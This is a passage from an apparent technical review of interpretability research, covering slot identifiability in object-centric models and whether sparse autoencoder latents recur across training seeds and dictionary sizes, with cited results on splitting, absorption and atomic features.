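The definition of *slot identifiability* assumes that a smooth, reversible process turns a list of object descriptions into an image. Each description is a vector of properties such as position, size and colour. A model achieves slot identifiability if each true description corresponds to exactly one slot in the model's representation, and a smooth, reversible function converts one into the other. The slot must contain everything about its object and nothing about any other. Slot identifiability doesn't guarantee that an object's properties are separated from each other, because a slot can store them in a different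 form, such as the sum and difference of size and brightness.

The process that generates the images must meet two conditions. One is *compositionality*, which means that each pixel in any scene depends on at most one object. The pixels an object affects can change when it moves.

*Irreducibility* prevents one description from containing two objects. It requires that however an object's pixels are split into two groups, the groups share information. This means that if we count the independent numbers each group depends on, the two counts add up to more than the count for all the pixels together. (Formally, these counts are ranks of matrices of derivatives.) If a single brightness controls both halves of a lamp, each half depends on one number and so does the whole lamp. The halves' counts add up to two, which is more than one, so the halves belong together. If each half has its own brightness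 and they share nothing else, the whole depends on two numbers, which is no more than the sum for the halves, so there are two lamps.

This gives an interesting answer to whether a car is one object or a body and four wheels. Suppose the body depends only on the car's position, while one wheel depends on that position and its own angle. The separate counts are one and two, but together they depend on only two numbers, so the wheel is part of the car. If the wheel could also roll away on its own, the total would be three, and it would count as a separate object. The right division therefore depends on how things vary across the possible scenes, and not on who draws the outlines. (Somebody still chooses the scenes.)

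Brady and colleagues prove that a model is slot-identifiable if it can reverse the process that generates the images without losing information and its decoder is compositional. The result holds however the objects' properties are correlated, as long as every combination is possible.

The proof relies on each slot having limited room. Suppose two balls each take two numbers to describe, and a model has two slots that hold two numbers each. If one slot drew half of each ball, it would need all four numbers, because each half depends on both of its ball's numbers. The slot has room for only two, so the model must either lose information or let another slot influence the same pixels, which violates compositionality.

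The argument works only if the slots together contain exactly as many numbers as the true descriptions, which is rarely the case in practice. Brady and colleagues tested existing models with four slots of 16 numbers each on images of two to four simple shapes with only five properties each. The spare capacity appeared to hold information about other objects, although the decoders probably ignored it. Even so, models that reconstructed the images well and in which each pixel depended mainly on one slot tended to recover the objects better, as the theory predicts.

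Translucent objects, reflections and the edges where one object hides another break compositionality, because a single pixel can depend on two objects. There is also a problem if the process that generates the image treats all slots identically. Swapping two descriptions then leaves the image unchanged, as with the two interchangeable blue balls, so the process isn't strictly reversible. Brady and colleagues expect that the theorem can accommodate this but leave the proof to later work.

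### New combinations of objects

The theorem for slots requires training images that cover every combination of properties, which is unrealistic for scenes with many objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) requires only that every possible version of each object appear somewhere in training, so most combinations can be missing. In one of the paper's examples, a model is trained on some images with a red square and others with a blue triangle, and should then handle images with both.

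They require an *additive decoder*, which draws a separate image from each slot and adds the images up:

x̂ = φ₁(s₁) + φ₂(s₂) + …

Here sⱼ is a slot and φⱼ is the function that draws it. Since no slot affects how another is drawn, a decoder that draws the square and the triangle correctly in familiar scenes also draws them correctly in a new combination. The usual decoder for slot attention isn't additive. Its masks must sum to 1 at each pixel, so altering one slot can change another's contribution.

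Even with a good decoder, the encoder may encode unfamiliar images incorrectly. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a training loss for *compositional consistency*. They mix slots from two training images, decode the mixture into a new image, and train the encoder to recover the mixed slots from it. They prove that a model with an additive decoder identifies the objects in all combinations if it reconstructs the training images perfectly, satisfies this consistency requirement, and meets Brady and colleagues' conditions. The training combinations must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two combinations in the set is also in the set.

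They tested this with slot attention on images of two simple shapes that never overlapped. All versions scored 0.99 on familiar combinations. The scores below are for new combinations, and measure how much of the variation in the objects' properties the slots predict and how much of the variation in the images the model reconstructs.

| Version | Objects' properties | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
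| Standard slot attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With consistency loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder made little difference on its own, while the consistency loss helped considerably. The standard version's weakness didn't show up in the near-perfect scores on familiar combinations. But these are very easy images. Wiedemer and colleagues note that additive decoders can't properly represent objects that interact in the image, and that random mixing could produce impossible scenes, such as ones with two backgrounds.

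### How the two theories differ

| | Sparse dictionaries | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| What is unique | each direction and its strength | each object's vector, apart from how it stores the properties |
| How units combine | their directions overlap and add up | each pixel depends on one object |
| What limits the units | few are active at a time | the slots have no spare room |
| Variety needed for exact uniqueness | every set of K features | every combination of properties, or every version of each object with an additive decoder and a consistent encoder |
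| The number of units | follows from the assumptions | fixed in advance |

Both theories describe the data as a sum, but they rule out different ways of mixing up the units. In superposition, many features affect the same numbers, so separating them requires sparsity. In a compositional image, objects don't share pixels, but a slot could still combine pieces of several objects.

The difference in the last row matters most for counting. Under Peng and colleagues' assumptions, the exact activations determine how many kinds of feature there are. Brady and colleagues assume a fixed number of objects and give the model the right capacity for them, so their theorem concerns how to divide a scene into a known number of instances and can't be used to find that number.

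The theorem for slots is also about images, whereas the methods that work on photographs reconstruct the features of a pretrained network. In a network such as DINO, the vector for each patch contains information from other patches. The vector for a patch in the middle of one dog may therefore depend on the dog beside it, and compositionality would then fail even if the dogs shared no pixels.

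## Do the same units return when training is repeated?

Nobody can check whether a real network meets the assumptions of the uniqueness theorems, but researchers can train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same network, with the same data and settings, and compare the results. They change only the *seed*, the number that determines the random starting weights. If the latents are units of the network, the second run should produce them again.

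### How to match two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so the twelfth latent in one dictionary may correspond to the nine-thousandth in another. Researchers therefore match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and usually require at least 0.7. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations almost never reach 0.2, so chance doesn't explain matches at this level. But two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, and the best approximation of one by a multiple of the other misses about half of its squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

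Researchers can match each latent to the most similar latent in another run, or pair the latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity. If one run has two similar latents for Arabic script and the other has one, nearest matching matches both to that one, while one-to-one matching leaves one of the two with a poor match. In practice, though, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical sets of matched latents.

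The criterion for a match matters more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) match latents twice, by decoder directions and by encoder weights. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count and two looser measures: the share of latents whose similarity to their nearest counterpart is above 0.7, and the average similarity to the nearest counterpart.

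Average similarities are the hardest results to interpret. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found an average similarity of about 0.5 between TopK dictionaries for DINOv2, an image network. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts returned and half were new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every latent were 60 degrees from its partner, and then none would count as returning at a similarity threshold of 0.7.

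### How much do two runs share?

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on activations from Pythia 160M, a small language model, and found that the two shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. When they extended the Pythia experiment to nine runs, about 35% of a typical run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This unmatched share fell slowly with each added run, and the trend suggested that some latents would remain unmatched no matter how many runs they added.

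Many unmatched latents had convincing labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. A single run therefore probably misses many latents that researchers would have put on the list.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary trained on part of the data eventually agrees with one trained on all of it if four conditions hold: both runs have the same objective, their samples become representative, training approaches the best solution, and only one best solution exists. The same reasoning applies to two runs with different seeds, so if their dictionaries persistently disagree, at least one condition has failed.

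Disagreement between training runs doesn't show what caused it. Paulo and Belrose blame training, because the loss has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve. Another possible explanation is that several dictionaries are equally good. Reconstruction scores do little to separate these explanations, since Ghosh and colleagues found dictionaries that reconstructed activations nearly as well as a reference dictionary but strictly matched only 2% of its latents.

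### Ninety-six runs on one layer

With only two runs, a latent that usually returns might happen to be missing from the second. Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries to estimate how often each latent returns. They took the 16,384 latents in one dictionary and looked for a decoder match of at least 0.7 for each latent in each of the other 95 dictionaries. On average, a latent returned in about 75% of runs.

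They call a latent *stable* if it returns in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it returns in at most 5%. By this definition, 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and the remaining 38% fell in between. (Another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.) The 75% isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match and used a different network and a smaller dictionary.

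Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. A typical stable latent fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, while a typical unstable one fired on words starting with "wr". The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the automatic labels for stable latents and 4% of those for unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11% and 39%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

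Unstable latents also contributed less to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, which more than made up for unstable latents firing less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged reconstruction much more, and it also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions more.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. If latents returned only because of how researchers train sparse autoencoders, they should return just as often in this network. Instead, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still received good labels. This is fairly strong evidence that the stable latents reflect something GPT-2 learned.

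More training reduced the unstable share, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The share also varied by layer. With 16,384 latents, 22% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Latents that don't return in a second run may still describe a part of activation space that the second run also captures. Suppose one run has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has them along (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). The first latent has no match with a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the second run, yet both pairs span the same plane.

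Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern by finding the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents. These directions accounted for most of the unstable latents in other runs, almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. So the unstable latents spanned much the same region, or *subspace*, in each run, but each run divided it into latents differently.

However, the subspace is large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents occupied about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (65%), compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance, so the agreement is less striking than in the example with a plane.

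Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features to show that a shared subspace can cause instability. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The latents for the first 80 returned in nearly every run. Those for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time and often did not match the true directions, although the runs recovered much the same subspace.

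The 20 features were real, so a latent can fail to return even when the region it describes contains separate features. Counting dimensions doesn't give 20 either, because the subspace has only two dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the missing features by clustering the reconstruction errors, but they had to specify how many features to look for.

The paper acknowledges that real networks may be unstable for other reasons. For example, a continuous concept may have no preferred set of directions.

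### Do matched latents have the same effect?

Two latents can have similar directions but fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compared the effects of removing them. Li trained five sparse autoencoders in each of three settings, on activations from DINOv2 and SigLIP, another image network. He subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. Then he did the same with its match from another run.

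A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. A second change in the same direction but half as large would only just pass.

| Network and layer | Latents per dictionary | Pairs tested | Encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7 | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 2,560 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
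| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,560 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed had both similarities above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed, including 208 of the 512 in the first setting. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents, no pair passed, so the successes aren't due to chance.

A latent might fail because the second run splits it into several. Li tested this by replacing the match with a weighted mixture of all the latents in the second dictionary. In the first setting, this raised passes only from 304 to 345, so splitting explains few of the failures.

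A formula for the difference at the edited layer, before the later layers run, shows why 0.7 is too lenient:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the latents' activation values across inputs, and r is the second latent's overall strength divided by the first's. Even if two latents fire in the same pattern (ρ = 1), a c of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51, about twice the 25% limit. A pair can pass only if c times ρ is at least 0.87. Li found that applying the limit to this error correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs.

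The usual threshold therefore overstates how many units return, if the same unit must also have the same effect. The 12% may be unusually low, though, because the dictionaries for that setting were not very sparse, with an average of 552 latents active per token. Li also trained every dictionary on only 4,000 images.

### Are latents with close neighbours less stable?

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many close neighbours were more stable than those with few. They had expected crowded latents to be the least stable, which should be the case if instability comes from the freedom to choose directions within a region.

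They measured *crowding* as a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In three runs of 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, crowding predicted which latents were stable with an AUC of 0.816, where guessing would give 0.5. How often a latent fired was a much weaker predictor, with an AUC of 0.610. Combining both with four other statistics raised the AUC to 0.869.

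Lim and colleagues found that matched latents tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. They checked this because a crowded latent might be easier to match, since any of several neighbours in the other run could be close enough. Agreement was highest among the most crowded latents. The matches therefore seem genuine, at least in what the latents respond to, although nobody removed the latents to compare their effects.

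Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that the autoencoder must represent in every run, while isolated latents often arise by chance from the initialisation. This is plausible but untested. Like Gerasimov and colleagues, they also used the same data order in every run, which probably makes latents easier to match. Their result still counts against the simple idea that closely packed latents are interchangeable, but it is compatible with a looser version of the subspace explanation, because latents can share a subspace of hundreds of dimensions without being close neighbours.

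### Ways to make runs agree

Changing how the autoencoder enforces sparsity can make its latents more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the original version, with ReLU and a penalty on latent activity, was the most stable. With 62 latents active on average, 81% of its latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable. But it explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for TopK with 64 active. TopK also becomes more stable when fewer latents can be active, but it then reconstructs the activations less accurately.

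A second approach pools several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the directions from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that returned most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. This method requires training several dictionaries to produce one, and much of the stability comes from selecting stable latents at the start. Some of those latents moved towards less stable directions during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

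Fel and colleagues instead proposed *archetypal* sparse autoencoders, in which each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of actual activations. This restricts what the dictionary can represent, so a relaxed version allows small departures to improve reconstruction. They reported that both versions were far more stable than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability came from the experimental design. Fel and colleagues had started every archetypal run from the same dictionary, made from the centres of clusters in the data, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different random starts on activations from Pythia 160M, and found that the archetypal constraint made the runs converge more slowly. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (one minus the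 cosine similarity) from each direction to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35 for archetypal dictionaries and 0.17 for ordinary TopK ones.

Brzozowski and Chung also point out that cosine similarity can be misleading when all the directions share an offset. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if we add a third number, 2, to both, their similarity becomes 0.8 and they count as a match. Brzozowski and Chung found no step in the public code for archetypal autoencoders that removes such an offset. The original results are no longer evidence that anchoring makes independent runs converge, though they leave open whether it has other benefits.

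*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sparse autoencoder's encoder with the step-by-step search used in sparse coding. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse coding learned poor dictionaries when there were many features. Choi and colleagues add a step that re-estimates the values without the sparsity penalty, and a second penalty on similar directions that are active together. Across four small vision and language models, the average similarity between matched directions from repeated training runs was 0.84. This was 17.6% higher than the average for six kinds of sparse autoencoder, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The search makes training slower, and nobody has shown that the gain extends to models with billions of parameters.

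Their tests also show that duplicate latents can inflate agreement. For CLIP, an image network, leaving out the second penalty raised the average similarity from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were then duplicates. A set of latents that repeats its most reliable members will match another such set well, but it will contain fewer distinct units.

### Is forced agreement evidence of real units?

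Agreement between runs is evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish *stability* (agreement at the end of training) from *stabilisation* (convergence from different starting points). Using the same seed twice is enough to produce stability, and researchers sometimes do this unintentionally. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for a whole collection of sparse autoencoders, and they think this probably contributed to another team's success in matching latents between layers.

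A method can also produce the same answer from every starting point because its rules leave little choice. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. It normally gives the same directions every time, but it can never give more directions than the activations have dimensions, even if there are more concepts than that. Similarly, in the earlier example of dividing a map into squares, two surveyors who follow the same rule will draw identical squares whatever the country looks like.

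So a constraint that makes runs agree needs independent support. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more consistent dictionaries also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. This is encouraging, but the artificial activations were sums of separate features, and it is in doubt whether the activations of real networks are. The control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 is more persuasive, because the training method was the same and the agreement largely disappeared.

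Even genuine agreement between seeds may not show how many concepts there are, because different methods can each give consistent results but divide the activations differently. With 12,288 latents for CLIP, about 9,000 returned consistently under Choi and colleagues' method, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. The ReLU autoencoder had one latent for beer bottles, while Choi and colleagues' method had five similar ones for details such as the neck of the bottle, the bubbles and beer in a glass.

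## Does the number of units depend on the size of the dictionary?

Repeated runs usually have the same number of latents, so their agreement can't show whether that number affects the units they find. The dictionaries described so far range from 768 latents to more than 33 million. If a larger dictionary kept all the units of a smaller one and added others, the additions could be concepts that the smaller one had missed. But if it divided or recombined the old units, the count would depend mostly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

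### Splitting, composition and absorption

The best-known effect of a larger dictionary is *splitting*, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for passages that encode ordinary text.

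Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on word pieces starting with a lower-case "l", and another on those starting with a capital "L". They don't think this split is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to recognise and either version may be more useful for a given task. The split matters more for counting, because "starts with L" is one unit in one list and two in another.

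*Composition* merges concepts that could have stayed separate. A sparse autoencoder would do this because it can lower the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues use the example of an imaginary network with three colours and three shapes. Suppose each colour and shape has its own direction of length one, all six directions are perpendicular, and every picture contains one colour and one shape at strength 1. With six latents, a blue square activates "blue" and "square" at 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. With nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, it activates only "blue square". That latent's direction is the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, shortened to length one, so its value is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

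Both dictionaries reconstruct every picture exactly, but the one with nine latents has the lower loss because its penalty is lower. An autoencoder with only six latents can't learn that dictionary. Adding even a seventh latent for "blue square" would lower the penalty on one ninth of the pictures, if all nine combinations are equally common. The difference between the two dictionary sizes grows quickly with more attributes. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes need 30 latents if they stay separate and 1,000 if every combination gets its own, even though the network represents the same information in both cases.

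In *absorption*, a broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "short" along perpendicular directions, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two latents could fire on this word, one for each feature. But if the latent for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction, it can represent the word by itself, which saves as much as the latent for blue squares did. The "starts with S" latent then still fires on "sun" and "seven" but not on "short".

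Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with artificial data. They placed four features along perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the narrower feature's latent absorbed the broader feature's direction, and the broader feature's latent stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present. The dictionary had the right number of latents, so choosing the right size isn't enough to prevent absorption.

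They also found it in Gemma 2 2B when they prompted the model for the first letter of a word. One latent identified words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). It didn't fire on "short", but a latent for that specific word did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

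Removing the "short" latent affected the model's preference for S as the answer far more than removing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues deleted the part of its direction that matched the probe, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that, judging by its label, was only about the word "short". They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

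### What does a small dictionary miss?

To see how much of a larger dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues developed *stitching*, which moves latents from one dictionary to another. They add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it *novel*. If the error rises, the latent overlaps with information the smaller dictionary already represented, so the reconstruction includes that information twice. They call such latents *reconstruction latents*.

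Trying every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity serves as a shortcut. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the smaller dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold that best separated helpful from harmful additions was about 0.4.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with a dictionary of 768 latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.589 on inputs where this latent fired, while the larger one's rose by 0.293. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents overlapped, so random variation probably explains few of the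 657.

The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the larger ones seem to be incomplete too:

| Latents in the GPT-2 dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The improvements get smaller, but the error is still falling at the largest size. If GPT-2 had 20,000 features and the autoencoders found them all, the error should have stopped falling after about 20,000 latents. (It could also fall for other reasons, such as composition, which makes room for more information within the same number of active latents.)

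Overlapping latents are a bigger problem for the idea of a fixed list. The dictionary of 1,536 latents has 879 overlapping ones, but the smaller dictionary has only 768 latents in total, so at least 111 of the overlapping latents must be extra versions of something the smaller dictionary already had. Leask and colleagues could swap whole groups of related latents between the dictionaries, and the larger dictionary's group almost always needed fewer active latents per input. Some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

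### Taking latents apart

If the latents of a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to break them into parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder instead of a network's activations. They described each of the 49,152 directions in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries as a combination of about four of 2,304 *meta-latents*.

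The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The rugby latent's meta-latents included ones for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R, and those of the latent for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

To test whether the parts made sense in general, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right for 73% of the 1,000 latents sampled, compared with 20% for guessing. The wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

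The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. A large dictionary's latents can therefore be described fairly well as combinations of a small dictionary's latents.

This is good evidence that many latents share parts, but it doesn't fully show that "Einstein" is only a combination of them. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could contain something specific to Einstein, which would make the latent a separate unit that points partly towards scientists and Germany. The method also doesn't show how many parts there are, because the researchers chose both the number of meta-latents and roughly how many to use at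 a time.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

### Do the same directions appear at every size?

Peng and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to conclude that units depend on dictionary size. Under their theory of atomic features, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common atoms, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested three predictions of the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the embeddings of about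 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many directions in a small dictionary have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues matched directions one-to-one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a direction *persistent* if it had a match in every larger dictionary. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing when the latents fired, instead of their directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

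The result was weaker at two other sizes. The last two columns below show what happened when the researchers allowed 128 active latents per text in the smaller dictionary, instead of the original 32 or 64:

| Latents | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

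The headline figure of about 70% persistence is therefore for a favourable size. Dictionary size explains only some of the failures to persist. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents with a new seed, only 54.5% of its directions returned, hardly more than the 48.5% that persisted in the two larger dictionaries. Most of the directions that fail to persist at this size may therefore be unstable across seeds. At 512 latents, 91.8% returned with a new seed but only 59.2% persisted, so size seems to matter much more for very small dictionaries, although a direction there also needs matches in eight larger dictionaries rather than two.

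Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts. Larger dictionaries also kept a similar number of broad latents while adding narrow ones. By contrast, when the researchers grouped the same texts with k-means, a standard clustering method, increasing the number of clusters made all of them narrower.

### Shared directions in different data

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both texts. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text. Two collections came from splitting the datasets into those based on Wikipedia and the rest, two came from splitting the same datasets at random, and the fifth contained all of the data. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of dictionaries.

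In a comparison using principal component analysis, at most 15% of the directions matched, and the median was 1%. The difference suggests that similar data alone don't explain the shared latents. But principal components are a weak baseline, because each one has to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so a small change in the data can alter many of them. The range also includes comparisons with the full collection, which contains the texts in the other four.

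Latents that fired often in both collections were much more likely to have a counterpart than those that were rare in one of them. This may be the most persuasive detail, since we'd expect it if both dictionaries contained items from the same underlying list. However, common latents also have more training examples and may be easier to learn for that reason alone.

### Broad concepts that disappear and return

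The third prediction is that a broad latent that splits as the dictionary grows will reappear when the dictionary grows further. If a broad concept and its narrower versions are all atoms, a large enough dictionary should recover all of them.

Peng and colleagues used three sets of concepts with known hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each concept, they chose the latent and threshold that best identified it in one part of the data, then measured their F1 score on the rest. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

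The clearest example of a return was the latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The table shows how often the best latent for this concept fired on words with three particular beginnings:

| Latents | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents in the dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of these words instead of the general latent. With 131,072 latents, each beginning still had its own latent, but the general latent again fired on nearly all the words.

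However, the largest dictionary could also use more latents at a time. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in the dictionaries of 512 and 2,048, and 128 in the largest. When they repeated the test with 128 at every size, using dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, the temporary loss disappeared. They did not retest the dictionary of 2,048. They suggest that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. If so, researchers could avoid splitting by changing one setting, which would favor the view that features are atomic. But the result also makes the return of the "a" latent weak evidence for the original prediction, which was about what happens as dictionaries grow.

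They explain the pattern with a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". A dictionary with room for one latent mixes all three into a latent that fires on every pet. With room for two, the best solution is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. Peng and colleagues call these mixtures *molecules*. With room for three, each atom can have its own latent, but the third latent helps only if two latents can be active at once, since a text about a cat then needs both "pet" and "cat".

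This explanation doesn't fully answer Chanin and colleagues, whose artificial dictionary had enough latents and still showed absorption. The difference lies partly in how strongly the features occur. Let a₁ and z₁ be the direction and strength of "pet", and a₂ and z₂ those of "cat". An absorbing dictionary uses the fact that

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ − z₂)a₁ + z₂(a₁ + a₂)

If both strengths are always 1, as in Chanin and colleagues' experiment, z₁ − z₂ is zero and the "pet" latent never fires on cats. But if a text has a "pet" strength of 0.5 and a "cat" strength of 1, the "pet" latent would need a value of −0.5, which isn't allowed. Peng and colleagues assume that such texts occur, which rules out the absorbing solution. The assumption seems reasonable for topics but may be less so for spelling, since the strengths of "short" and "starts with S" might hardly vary in the word "short".

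The "a" latent could also still miss a few particular words. With 131,072 latents, it missed 5% of the "ab" words and 7% of the "ap" words. If a latent for a single word absorbed the first letter, as the "short" latent did, these figures would barely change.

### Which dictionary contains the parts?

Under the atomic theory, a larger dictionary should contain novel latents, because a smaller one has too few latents to represent the rarer atoms. The 657 novel latents in GPT-2 are therefore consistent with the theory. The two groups disagree about the overlapping latents, which is a narrower disagreement than their conclusions suggest.

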